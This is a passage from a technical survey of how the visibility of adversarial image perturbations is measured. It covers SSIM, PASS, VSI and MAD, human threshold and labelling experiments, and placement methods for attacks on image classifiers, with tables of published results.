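|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 41.8% | 26.5% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| FFA | 47.2% | 38.1% | 36.6% | 30.0% |

The attacks are about 5 points apart without a quality requirement and 19 points apart at a cut-off of 0.99, so how much better FFA appears depends on the cut-off.

The figure of 0.95 comes from *Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm* (Flynn, Ward and colleagues, 2013), which reports a pilot study run on the web with 30 participants. The study used six greyscale photographs, each compressed as a JPEG to ten SSIM levels between 0.82 and 0.999. Participants saw the original beside a compressed copy, or beside itself, and answered "identical" or "different". The threshold for each photograph was the lowest SSIM level at which at least half of them answered "identical". It was 0.96 for four photographs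 and 0.92 for the other two, an average of about 0.95.

This is weak evidence for a general cut-off. The threshold is defined so that up to half of viewers can still see the difference. At an SSIM of 0.94, 77% of participants noticed the compression in an image of an eagle, but only 32% noticed it in a landscape. Flynn and colleagues point out that their sample was small and that they used only greyscale images. They also tested only JPEG compression, whose blocky damage looks quite different from adversarial noise.

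An attack's score also depends on the photograph. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, altered photographs of twelve celebrities so that a face recognition network mistook each of them for thousands of other people. With one version of the attack, the average PASS was 0.961 for Hugh Laurie and 0.993 for Ewan McGregor. Rozsa, Günther and Boult suggest that an unusual face needs a larger change than an average one.

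### SSIM in place of the norm

PASS checks an image after the attack. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, put SSIM into the attack itself, replacing the cap on a pixel norm with a minimum similarity. The attack looks for a change δ that makes the classifier fail while SSIM(x, x + δ) stays above a chosen level. Because SSIM is awkward to optimise directly, they set separate minimums for the brightness and contrast-and-structure parts of the formula and adjust the penalty for violating each one during the search. As written, their formula uses the mean and variance of the whole image instead of sliding windows, so noise in an empty corner is compared with the variance of the entire image.

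They attacked networks trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks, and compared their method with PGD and the elastic net attack (ENet), which penalizes both the L2 norm of the changes and the sum of their absolute values. They ran their own attack from two starting points, the original image and ENet's result.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, PGD with a cap of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale succeeded on only 7% of images. ENet and both SSIM attacks succeeded on all or almost all of them. The SSIM constraint does not explain that gap, because ENet does equally well without it and, like the SSIM attacks, has no fixed norm budget. The difference lies in the images. ENet turned one handwritten 3 into something barely recognisable, with an SSIM of 0.39. The SSIM attack that started from ENet's result reached 0.58 and left a legible 3, with nearly the same norms:

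| Attack on the digit 3 | Sum of absolute changes | L2 | L∞ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENet | 10.95 | 2.69 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| SSIM attack started from ENet | 10.88 | 2.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Every successful image from the SSIM attacks on MNIST had an SSIM of at least 0.5, and more than 80% of the digits could be attacked successfully at 0.8 or higher.

Hameed and György also tested three hardened networks on a second dataset, CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. With no minimum SSIM, both SSIM attacks succeeded every time against all three networks, while ENet sometimes failed against two of them. On the network that had best withstood PGD, the SSIM attack beat ENet by 10 percentage points when images needed an SSIM of at least 0.8, and by 20 points at 0.9. Of the SSIM attack's successful images, 0.65% scored below 0.7, compared with 4.5% of ENet's.

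They also used SSIM to discard bad images from an ordinary attack, PGD. When they raised its cap to 20/255, some pictures of deer and aeroplanes looked like a frog, a dog or a bird, and a network that changes its answer on such pictures has not really made a mistake. They judged by inspection that images scoring at least 0.7 usually remain recognisable. Because PGD produces an image at each of its 20 steps, they could pick the successful image with the highest score. With that selection, requiring a score of at least 0.7 barely lowered PGD's success rate.

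Hameed and György did not collect ratings from viewers, and an attack that optimises SSIM will naturally score well on it. They also judged the changes in CIFAR-10 images with SSIM scores of at least 0.95 to be "not truly imperceptible". Their results support using SSIM to filter out ruined images much better than they support using it to guarantee that changes are invisible.

### What SSIM misses

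Many programs convert images to greyscale before computing SSIM, and colours that differ greatly can have the same grey value. Blue contributes only about 11% of the grey value. Raising the blue value of every pixel in a mid-grey image by 40 raises the grey value by less than 5, and the score stays above 0.999 despite an obvious blue tint. *Understanding SSIM* shows similar pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99, and advises against using SSIM on colour images. Computing the score separately for red, green and blue and averaging the three, as Hameed and György did, catches more, but weights the channels equally instead of by how people see colour. Recolouring attacks benefit most from a greyscale score.

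SSIM also doesn't account for viewing distance. A fine checkerboard of black and white pixels and a plain mid-grey square can look the same from far enough away, yet their SSIM is 0.0036. MS-SSIM helps with such patterns, but its exponents were set using the judgments of viewers at one fixed distance.

The most serious gap for adversarial examples is that no SSIM value marks the point at which people start to notice a change. Wang, Bovik and colleagues deliberately avoided building on threshold experiments, because most images they wanted to judge had damage well above the threshold. The formula shows what happens when someone imposes a threshold afterwards. For an image made up entirely of one kind of patch, these are the largest changes that still score 0.95:

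| Image | Kind of change | Largest change allowed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Brightness shift | Less than 1 step out of 255 |
| Flat mid-grey | Noise | About 1.75 steps |
| Mid-grey, variance 100 | Noise | About 3.7 steps |
| Mid-grey, variance 1,600 | Noise | About 13 steps |
| Mid-grey | Brightness shift | About 48 steps |

A mid-grey image can thus become 48 steps brighter and still pass, even though anyone would see the change beside the original. A black image that becomes 2 steps brighter scores about 0.62 and fails, although *Understanding SSIM* notes that people can hardly tell it from the original.

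Another problem is that averaging over windows can hide local damage. If nine tenths of the windows are untouched and the rest score 0.5, the image also scores 0.95, even if the damage is on a face in the middle of the picture. Wang, Bovik and colleagues mentioned that a weighted average could emphasize the regions people look at, but they weighted every window equally.

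## Indices built for salient regions and barely visible changes

SSIM gives every window of an image equal weight, and no SSIM value marks the point at which people start to notice a change. Two other image-quality indices address these gaps. The visual saliency-induced index (VSI) gives more weight to regions that draw the eye, and Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) includes a model of which changes are too faint to see. Both were designed for compression, blur and ordinary noise, so it is an open question how well they suit adversarial examples.

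### Weighting by visual saliency

A saliency-weighted index starts from a map of local scores, such as SSIM's window scores, and replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the local score at location i and wᵢ is the saliency there. Such indices assume that damage annoys viewers more in places that attract their attention, as *VSI* (Zhang, Shen and Li, 2014) explains. Some earlier researchers took the weights from eye-tracking or marked the important regions by hand. VSI gets its weights from a saliency model, a program that uses features such as brightness and colour to predict which regions will draw the eye.

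Zhang and colleagues also noticed that damage alters the saliency map. Using TID2013, a collection of 3,000 damaged images with viewers' ratings, they compared the map of each damaged image with that of its original. The maps usually differed more when viewers had rated the damage as worse. VSI therefore uses saliency twice, as a weight and as one of the features it compares.

Saliency maps respond poorly to two kinds of damage. They record how much a pixel stands out from its surroundings, so lowering the contrast of a whole photograph leaves them almost unchanged. They also respond weakly to changes in colour saturation. To cover these cases, VSI compares the gradient of the two images, meaning how steeply brightness changes at each pixel (not the gradient that attacks use), and two colour channels. Each comparison has the same form as SSIM's brightness term. For saliency values V in the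 original and V′ in the altered image,

S_V = (2VV′ + C₁) / (V² + V′² + C₁)

S_G does the same for the gradient, and S_C multiplies two such terms, one for each colour channel. The local score and the final index are

s = S_V · S_G^0.40 · S_C^0.02

VSI = Σ s · max(V, V′) / Σ max(V, V′)

A location's weight is the larger of its saliency values in the two images, so it counts heavily if it stands out in either one. For example, noise that makes an empty patch of sky conspicuous raises that patch's weight.

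The exponents give colour little weight. A gradient similarity of 0.1 multiplies the local score by 0.40, while a colour similarity of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.95. A recolouring attack could therefore change every hue in a photograph and still score well, unless it also changed the saliency map. Zhang and colleagues chose the exponents, and one saliency model out of eight, to get the best SROCC on 544 distorted versions of eight photographs.

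Comparing all three features and taking a plain average gave an SROCC of 0.870 on TID2013. Adding the saliency weights raised it modestly, to 0.897. More accurate gaze prediction does not reliably produce a better quality index, so the benefit may not come entirely from knowing where people look.

The saliency comparison probably adds little when the distortion is faint. For the mildest Gaussian noise in TID2013, the mean squared difference between saliency maps was 2.7 millionths, compared with 244 millionths for the strongest spatially correlated noise. S_V stays close to 1 when the maps are nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues motivate the index with distortions well above the threshold of visibility, but many adversarial examples lie near or below that threshold.

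### Should the object or the sky count for more?

The weights themselves matter at any level of damage. Suppose a textured object fills 20% of a photograph and a flat background fills the rest. Random noise of 8 steps per pixel gives an SSIM of 0.98 on strong texture and 0.48 on a flat patch, as the patches in the last section showed. The plain mean is

0.2 · 0.98 + 0.8 · 0.48 = 0.58

If each pixel of the object counts four times as much as a background pixel, the score becomes

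(4 · 0.2 · 0.98 + 0.8 · 0.48) / (4 · 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.73

The image has not changed, but its score is now considerably better. If a smooth object such as a face stands in front of busy foliage instead, the score gets worse.

| Photograph with the same noise throughout | Plain mean | Object weighted 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Textured object, flat background | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Smooth object, textured background | 0.88 | 0.73 |

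The second row better supports saliency weighting. Grain across a face is hard to overlook, and a plain mean of 0.88 understates it because the foliage hides the noise everywhere else. The weighting is also reasonable for someone who scrolls past a picture with no original to compare it with and no reason to suspect anything, because that person will look mostly at the object.

Some attacks rely on this. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a dual-perturbation attack that gives the background a much larger budget than the object. In one experiment, the budget was 20 for the background and 2 for the object. The attack can also penalise changes that make the background conspicuous. The researchers checked the result with DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people look. The object's saliency score was typically well above 0.5, and above 0.9 in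 most cases, so the background noise had not drawn the predicted gaze away from it. Moderately increasing the penalty weakened the attack only slightly.

The first row illustrates the argument against weighting by saliency. Faint grain shows first in a flat sky, where nothing hides it, and a viewer who suspects an alteration will look there. Zhang and colleagues cite eye-tracking work in which people looked at different regions when judging image quality than when viewing freely. However, the same line of research found that weights taken from free viewing improved quality metrics more than weights recorded while people were judging quality.

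Those results concern how well a metric predicts quality ratings. Whether someone detects a change is a separate question, and any average is a poor way to answer it. A viewer who spots grain in the sky has noticed the change, however clean the bird in the middle looks. For an attack that has to survive inspection, the score of 0.73 in the first row seems merely to reward the attacker for putting the noise where the weights are low, though it may be about right for an attack that only has to avoid annoying a casual viewer.

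### How Most Apparent Distortion detects faint damage

Larson and Chandler (2010) based MAD, the index in *Most apparent distortion*, on their own experience of comparing several damaged versions of one photograph. They searched for faint damage, often point by point against the original, but when the damage was obvious they judged how well they could still make out the subject. They concluded that one formula could not cover both cases, so MAD computes a detection score and an appearance score and blends them. Both scores are zero for identical images and rise with damage.

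The detection stage converts grey pixel values to the light that a standard screen would emit, then takes the cube root, because perceived lightness grows more slowly than physical light. It subtracts one image from the other to obtain an error image. Both the original and the error image then pass through a filter that imitates contrast sensitivity, the eye's varying sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns. For horizontal and vertical patterns, the filter multiplies each pattern by

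H(f) = 2.6 · (0.0192 + 0.228f) · exp( −(0.228f)^1.1 )

where f is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the viewer's visual field. H is about 0.98 at 4 cycles per degree, and the filter holds it there for all coarser patterns. Larson and Chandler assumed a viewing distance at which stripes one pixel wide reach 16 cycles per degree. H is 0.15 there, so the finest stripes keep less than a sixth of the strength of coarser ones. Diagonal patterns lose more, since people see them less well.

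To model masking, MAD next divides the images into overlapping blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and measures the contrast of the original, C_org, and of the error, C_err, in each block. Each contrast is a standard deviation divided by the block's mean lightness. For C_org, MAD uses the smallest standard deviation among the block's four quarters. This prevents an object's outline, which gives a block high contrast but hides noise poorly, from counting as texture.

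The visibility v of the error in a block is then

v = ln C_err − ln C_org, if ln C_err > ln C_org > −5

v = ln C_err + 5, if ln C_err > −5 ≥ ln C_org

v = 0 otherwise

The cut-off of −5 corresponds to a contrast of about 0.7%. Larson and Chandler chose it by inspecting masking maps and damaged images. Noise with a contrast of 0.02 gives these values:

| Patch | Contrast of the original | Visibility of the noise |
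|---|---|---|
| Flat | Below 0.0067 | 1.09 |
| Light texture | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Strong texture | 0.05 | 0 |

MAD multiplies v by D, the mean squared error of the filtered error image in the block, and combines the P blocks:

d_detect = √( (1/P) · Σ (v · D)² )

In the photograph of a textured object against a flat sky, the object would contribute nothing to the detection score if its texture had more contrast than the noise. The whole score would come from the sky, whereas saliency weighting emphasizes the object. Squaring before averaging also gives badly damaged blocks more influence. If a tenth of the blocks have a product of 1 and the rest have 0, the plain mean is 0.1 but d_detect is 0.32, so clean regions dilute local damage less.

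### Judging appearance and blending the scores

The appearance stage leaves out contrast sensitivity and masking. It passes each image through 20 log-Gabor filters, one for each combination of five scales and four orientations. Each filter responds to patterns of a particular fineness and direction, much as cells in the visual cortex do. In each block, MAD compares the standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the responses are) and kurtosis (how much extreme values dominate them) of the filter responses. It adds up the absolute differences, counting skewness twice, and combines the blocks as in the detection stage to give d_appear.

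The five scales have weights of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 5 and 6, from finest to coarsest. The two coarsest make up 83% of the total weight and the finest less than 4%. Blur, blocky compression and smooth perturbations alter coarse patterns, while noise that varies from pixel to pixel mostly affects the fine scales, which have little weight.

The final score is a weighted geometric mean:

MAD = d_detect^α · d_appear^(1−α)

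α = 1 / (1 + 0.467 · d_detect^0.130)

If the detection stage finds nothing visible, α is 1 and MAD is 0, whatever the appearance stage gives. As d_detect grows, α gradually falls and appearance counts for more. Starting from equal weights, a tenfold rise in d_detect lowers α only from 0.50 to 0.43. MAD is thus a continuous mixture of the two stages, even though the idea behind it is a change of strategy.

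Larson and Chandler tested each stage separately on the least and most damaged images in three collections of rated photographs. These images came from the top and bottom fifths of each collection's quality range, respectively. The table gives each stage's SROCC with viewers' ratings.

| Collection and damage | Detection stage | Appearance stage | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIQ, faint | 0.684 | 0.471 | 0.576 |
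| LIVE, faint | 0.696 | 0.182 | 0.532 |
| TID, faint | 0.334 | 0.258 | 0.318 |
| CSIQ, heavy | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.306 |
| LIVE, heavy | 0.479 | 0.786 | 0.558 |
| TID, heavy | 0.128 | 0.622 | 0.214 |

The detection stage does better on faint damage and the appearance stage on heavy damage in all three collections, as the theory predicts. The correlations are lower than those for whole collections, partly because images within a narrow range of quality are hard to rank. MS-SSIM reached 0.717 on the faint CSIQ images, slightly above the detection stage, so a simpler index can sometimes do as well. No index ranked the faint TID images well. Larson and Chandler say this is probably because the viewers used different screens in different lighting.

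### Why MAD suits adversarial noise, and where it may fail

Attackers want changes that people cannot see, so adversarial examples tend to fall in the range covered by MAD's detection stage. This stage does not penalize noise hidden in texture but heavily penalizes noise on a flat wall, whereas a pixel norm penalizes the same noise equally in both places. A strong transfer attack may still cause obvious damage, in which case the appearance stage contributes more to the score. In the laboratory study by Fezza and colleagues, MAD also agreed with viewers more closely than any other measure, while VSI did no better than PSNR.

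There is less reason to trust MAD's published constants on adversarial examples. Larson and Chandler set the blend and the scale weights to fit A57, an existing collection of rated images, and tested MAD mainly on compression, blur, contrast changes and ordinary noise. Fezza and colleagues warn that adversarial perturbations can have different properties from the distortions these metrics were designed to measure. MAD showed weaknesses even on ordinary noise. The table gives SROCC values for several kinds of distortion in TID.

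| Damage | PSNR | SSIM | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.863 |
| Noise mainly in colour | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.839 |
| Scattered extreme pixels | 0.918 | 0.759 | 0.512 |
| Solid blocks placed at random | 0.585 | 0.891 | 0.161 |

PSNR has an advantage here, because within one kind of noise the images differ mostly in how strong the noise is. The last two rows are more worrying. Larson and Chandler report that MAD performs poorly on unevenly spread damage and suggest that this is because it uses a single α for the whole image. Sparse attacks scatter a few extreme pixels, and the Square Attack changes random blocks, so MAD could rank their images badly.

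MAD is also weak on colour because it converts both images to greyscale. If an attack independently raises or lowers the red, green and blue values by 8, the grey values change by only about 5.3 (root mean square), so the squared error is less than half that of the colour image. A change that alters hue but leaves every grey value the same gets a MAD of exactly 0, the score for a perfect copy.

The masking model also doesn't account for pattern. It compares the amount of contrast in the original with the amount in the error, so vertical stripes over a horizontal weave count as hidden if the weave has more contrast. People would probably see the stripes more easily than the model predicts, because a texture hides noise best when the two look alike. Larson and Chandler describe the model as a reasonable approximation, and they had not tested MAD over a range of viewing distances.

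### Attacks that place noise by texture or saliency

An attacker can use the same ideas to decide where the noise should go. *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images* (Aksoy and Temizel, 2019) describes a method for making CAPTCHA images that fool software but stay easy for people to recognise. The method takes the noise from any existing attack and separates it into brightness and colour. It then reduces the colour part, which tends to look like coloured snow, and fades all the noise towards the edges of the image.

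The fading assumes that the object is near the centre, where most of the classifier's evidence presumably lies. In a 299 × 299 image, the weight falls only to about 74% of its central value at the middle of each edge and 54% in the corners. Because weaker noise may no longer fool the network, the method adjusts the strength of the attack to find the smallest perturbation in L2 norm that still fools it.

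L2 fell by 5.9% to 41.3% across three attacks and three networks, with an average drop of 22%. In the best case, FGSM against a ResNet50 network, fading alone lowered the average L2 from 40.8 to 30.2, and also reducing the colour noise lowered it to 24.0. These values correspond to typical changes of about 27, 20 and 16 steps out of 255, so the improvement is in a range people can see. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on another network, the starting L2 of 0.23 corresponds to about a tenth of one step, so reducing it further makes no visible difference.

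Aksoy and Temizel measured quality only with L2, so they could not test their claim that colour noise is especially distracting. Their method also concentrates noise on the object, where viewers look most, while the dual-perturbation attack moves it to the background. Placing noise on the object gives a lower L2 because it needs less noise in total, but the two methods rest on opposite assumptions about human attention.

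*CAMERAS* (2021) locates the important region more precisely. It maps how much each pixel influences the network, which differs from visual saliency. Confining PGD's noise to the most influential pixels, with an L∞ of 12/255, made the attack much less visible in the paper's illustration while preserving the fooling rate and the network's confidence in the wrong labels.

*Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers* (Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, 2019) uses SSIM to choose which pixels to change. At each iteration, the attack considers only the pixels whose change would affect the SSIM score least. These lie mostly in texture and along edges, which are also the features that classifiers rely on. The attack picks 20 of these pixels at random, changes each by one step and queries the target network to find out whether raising or lowering them helps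 more. All three colour values of a pixel move in the same direction, which avoids sudden changes of hue.

They tested this placement rule on a face recognition system, counting an attack as a failure if SSIM fell below 0.95.

| Pixels the attack may change | Success rate | SSIM | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 33% that affect SSIM least | 98.0% | 0.981 | 37.7 |
| The 66% that affect SSIM least | 94.2% | 0.976 | 38.6 |
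| All | 72.0% | 0.968 | 39.4 |

Restricting the attack to a third of the pixels raised its success rate by 26 points and improved SSIM but worsened PSNR. The quality figures cover only successful attacks, so the last row leaves out many of the hardest faces and probably overstates the unrestricted version's quality.

In a second test, Gragnaniello and colleagues replaced the SSIM limit with a minimum PSNR of 30 dB and compared their attack with four others, including BIM with full access to the network. This comparison is fairer because every attack succeeded on more than 90% of the images.

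| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | PIQE (lower is better) | BRISQUE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, white-box | 99.0% | 0.949 | 37.6 | 23.2 | 30.2 |
| Pixel-by-pixel queries | 99.2% | 0.944 | 37.3 | 22.4 | 30.3 |
| Random groups of pixels | 98.4% | 0.878 | 33.6 | 17.2 | 29.7 |
| Noise drawn from an estimated distribution | 90.9% | 0.940 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 30.4 |
| SSIM-guided placement | 99.6% | 0.965 | 35.4 | 14.8 | 35.0 |

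The no-reference metrics PIQE and BRISQUE give different attacks the best score for image quality. Gragnaniello and colleagues distrust both on faces of only 112 × 112 pixels, because such metrics were trained on large patches of high-resolution photographs. The new attack scores better on SSIM partly because it uses SSIM to choose which pixels to change. Gragnaniello and colleagues advise looking at the images, and in their examples the rival attacks leave odd patterns and colour distortions in flat areas of the face.

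Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022), in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images*, use a simpler rule that works with any attack. They measure how much each pixel's neighbourhood varies horizontally and vertically, and base the pixel's weight on the smaller value, so a straight edge does not count as texture. They multiply the noise by these weights at every step, then adjust the attack's strength to keep the fooling rate within half a percentage point of a target. The table shows results on 1,000 photographs for FGSM at a 60% fooling rate and BIM at 70%.

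| Attack and network | LPIPS before | LPIPS after | L2 before | L2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ResNet50 | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| FGSM, Inception-v3 | 0.0110 | 0.0052 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| BIM, ResNet50 | 0.0016 | 0.0012 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| BIM, Inception-v3 | 0.0037 | 0.0021 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

LPIPS fell by 25% to 53% while L2 rose, so an attacker who judged the method by L2 would reject it. But the LPIPS values are already tiny compared with those of the transfer attacks in the earlier studies, and a fall from 0.0016 to 0.0012 may not be visible to anyone. The ratings that Wang and colleagues gathered for their reshaped noise are better evidence that placement matters to people.

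Texture-guided placement also needs an image with enough texture. Karli and colleagues show images of an umbrella and a flag where their weighting did not help, presumably because large areas of plain colour leave few places to hide the noise.

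## Threshold and labelling experiments

The placement rules in the last section rest on guesses about what people notice, which researchers can check by showing people altered images. But "visible damage" can mean that viewers see a change, that it bothers them, or that they would now name the object differently. Someone can see faint grain on a photograph of a cat without minding it, or mind heavy grain but still call the animal a cat.

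The threat determines which question matters. An inspector who checks submitted photos for tampering only has to see that something has changed. A passer-by who sees a picture on a website isn't looking for changes, so the attack fails only if the damage is annoying or odd enough to draw attention. In a dataset of attacked images that keep their original labels, the risk is that an image no longer matches its label. Grain does no harm there, but if a handwritten 3 now reads as a 5, the dataset contains an error. Threshold experiments measure detection, rating scales measure annoyance, and labelling experiments test whether people now give the image a different label.

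### The equal-distance test

If a distance measure matches perception, every barely visible change should lie at the same distance from the original. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, turned this idea into an experiment. They took a photograph x and a fixed direction of change v, and raised the step count a in

x′ = x + a · v

until viewers first noticed a difference. Under a correct measure, the distance between x and x′ at that point would be the same for every v. The test works without anyone knowing what that distance is, so it doesn't depend on choosing the right budget.

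The photographs showed a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each was 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. Two of the ten directions were the noise patterns that FGSM and PGD produced against the Inception-v3 network. The other eight moved a chosen set of values by equal amounts towards the middle of the 0-to-255 range. The sets went from a single red value to every value in the photograph.

Participants pressed an arrow key to add one step of change and could undo steps at any time, back to the original. They submitted the image once it looked just noticeably different. In the eight constructed directions, they could give up if they still saw no difference at 128 steps. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers excluded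 anyone who submitted outside steps 18 to 22 on any of these checks, which left 42 people.

| Photo | What changed | Values changed | Median threshold (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Scattered red values | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | 8 × 12 pixel rectangle | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | 101 × 101 pixel rectangle | 30,603 | 12 |
| Panda | Scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 |
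| Panda | Scattered pixels, all three colours | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | 101 × 101 pixel rectangle | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Whole photograph | 268,203 | 9.5 |

The cat's first two rows are enough to rule out every pixel norm at once. If s values each change by a, then for any p above 0

p-norm = ( Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|^p )^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p)

When s is the same, two changes have equal norms only if a is also the same. But participants needed 62 steps to notice the scattered values and 37 to notice those around the eyes, so the norms at threshold differ by a factor of about 1.7 whatever p is. L0 is no better a measure, because it doesn't depend on how much each value changes.

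In the panda photograph, participants noticed a change to the central rectangle at 6 steps but a change to the whole image only at 9.5. This contradicts another prediction, that under any norm, spreading a change over more of the image should make it visible at fewer steps. Sen and colleagues suspect that the rectangle's border stands out on a black-and-white animal.

Changes with equal PSNR can look very different, as the worked example of grain, specks and brightening suggested and measurements on the macaw photograph show. Participants noticed PGD noise at a median L2 of 1,049, a PSNR of about 42 dB, but noticed the change that flattens the whole photograph's contrast only at an L2 of 4,402, or about 29.5 dB.

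### Errors in both directions at a budget of 8

*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on the same experiment, compares the thresholds with the usual L∞ budget of 8. Participants noticed the change to the panda at an L∞ of 4 along the FGSM direction, so someone with the original for comparison would probably notice the change in an FGSM image that used the full budget.

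The cat shows the opposite error. Inception-v3 labelled it "lynx" from step 20, but participants didn't notice the 8 × 12 rectangle until step 35, more than four times the budget of 8. Between those steps, the network misclassifies the image and the typical viewer doesn't notice the change. A defence that covers only changes of up to 8 offers no protection against such an image.

Sen and colleagues also summarise how badly each measure fits with a single ratio:

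κ = largest distance at threshold / smallest distance at threshold

taken over the ten directions. A perfect measure would score 1. Besides the norms, they tested earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's. They also tested 1 − SSIM and the Euclidean distance between the two images' features in the last hidden layer of Inception-v3.

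| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Deep features | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The 3-norm (the formula above with p = 3) fits best for two of the three photographs, although a ratio of 11 is still a poor fit. It also did best in the 2019 analysis, which compared the spread of each measure's threshold distances. It gives large changes more weight than L2 does but, unlike L∞, still depends on how many values change.

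These ratios overstate the problem for typical attacks, because each compares the two most extreme of ten hand-picked directions. For L2, the smallest distance comes from changing a single red value. About half the participants never noticed that change even at 128 steps, and the table leaves out their answers. Between PGD noise and the flattened macaw, the L2 ratio is about 4.2 instead of 95.7, which is still too large for one budget to work for both.

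The deep features seem to fail because PGD searches for changes that disturb the network as much as possible, so a barely visible step in its direction moves the features a long way. On the macaw, the median feature distance at threshold was 1.8 for 288 scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD noise. A distance taken from the attacked network will therefore tend to overstate the visible damage.

### Other ways to measure detection

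Sen and colleagues' participants decided for themselves when a change counted as noticeable, so a cautious person would get a higher threshold than an eager one with equally good eyesight. A design that includes identical pairs can correct for this. In an experiment from *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022), 50 online workers saw pairs of images and said whether the two were completely identical. Someone who always answers "different" is right about every altered image but wrong about every identical pair, and scores 50%. The perturbations were designed to disturb neurons in a brain area involved in recognising objects. At a perturbation size of 1, the workers' accuracy was 51%, which is close to chance.

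Testing each level of damage many times also gives a more reliable threshold than one key press. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) describes an experiment where five observers each judged 20 levels 15 times, making 1,500 forced choices. The threshold is the level at which a curve fitted to the answers reaches 75%. But the images came from an existing collection of rated distortions, so the result doesn't directly give a threshold for adversarial noise.

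Recent studies of attacks have mostly varied the size of the noise instead of its direction, so they cannot repeat the equal-distance test, but they show how detection rises with the size of the noise. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each ten bird photographs in five versions, one untouched and four attacked with L∞ caps of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Participants nearly always missed the smallest changes. They spotted most altered images at a cap of 4 and more than 80% at a cap of 8.

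This agrees well with the panda's threshold of 4, but these viewers were helped by instructions that showed examples of attacked images and by seeing every bird five times. Other attacks, photographs and instructions could give quite different rates at the same cap.

The answer options also affect how to interpret detection rates. In the face study from *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, volunteers picked the altered image in 35% of pairs at a cap of 4 and in 61% at a cap of 8. Some of the correct answers at a cap of 4 may reflect real detection, even though 35% is close to the rate expected from guessing among three options. The third option, "both images are the same", was always wrong, so a volunteer who saw no difference and said so each time would have scored zero.

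*IAP* (2025) tested patch attacks, which alter only one region of an image, by giving participants four options, including "both look clean". All 28 participants had a background in machine learning. They correctly picked out 94.5% of the images from the rival attack MPGD but only 4.2% of IAP's.

### Do people still give the same label?

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports three online studies, one for each norm, that tested whether keeping the norm of the changes small guarantees that people still recognise the image. The studies had 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 images of a single type, so nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The three types were unaltered images, ordinary adversarial examples, and images whose changes had a similar norm but were designed to mislead people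 as well as the network.

A researcher made the misleading digits by editing them by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's predictions. The attacks on the colour photographs started from versions with low SSIM or lowered SSIM as they ran. The table gives the share of labels that people got right.

| Dataset and size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Built to mislead people |
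|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, L0 of 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The hand-edited digits are the most striking result, and the participants who misread them were almost as confident as the others. An earlier experiment, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), had made L0 budgets look much safer. Its 349 participants correctly classified 90% of altered digits when the distortion was below about 14%, and 71% above that. Those digits came from an attack that was not designed to mislead people, so the 14% threshold applies to that attack's changes, not to L0 changes in general.

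The CIFAR-10 budgets in Sharif and colleagues' studies are large. On the 0-to-1 scale, an L∞ of 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the customary cap. An L2 of 6 on images this small is a root-mean-square change of about 28 steps. Changes that large make it less surprising that people mislabel the images.

### Why a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient

A small norm is not sufficient for similarity, because the misleading images in the table are within the budget but don't look like the originals to people. It is not necessary either, because slightly rotated or shifted images can look like the originals despite having large norms. Sharif and colleagues give the example of two small photographs that still look much like the originals after being turned and moved a little, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each changed and the L∞ was at least 0.87 out of a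 possible 1.

SSIM also fails in both directions. One of the shifted photographs scores only 0.36. In another example, swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig produced an image that scored 0.95 against the original, while a noisy copy with the right face scored 0.87. The face swap would meet the 0.95 cut-off that Rozsa and colleagues used for PASS.

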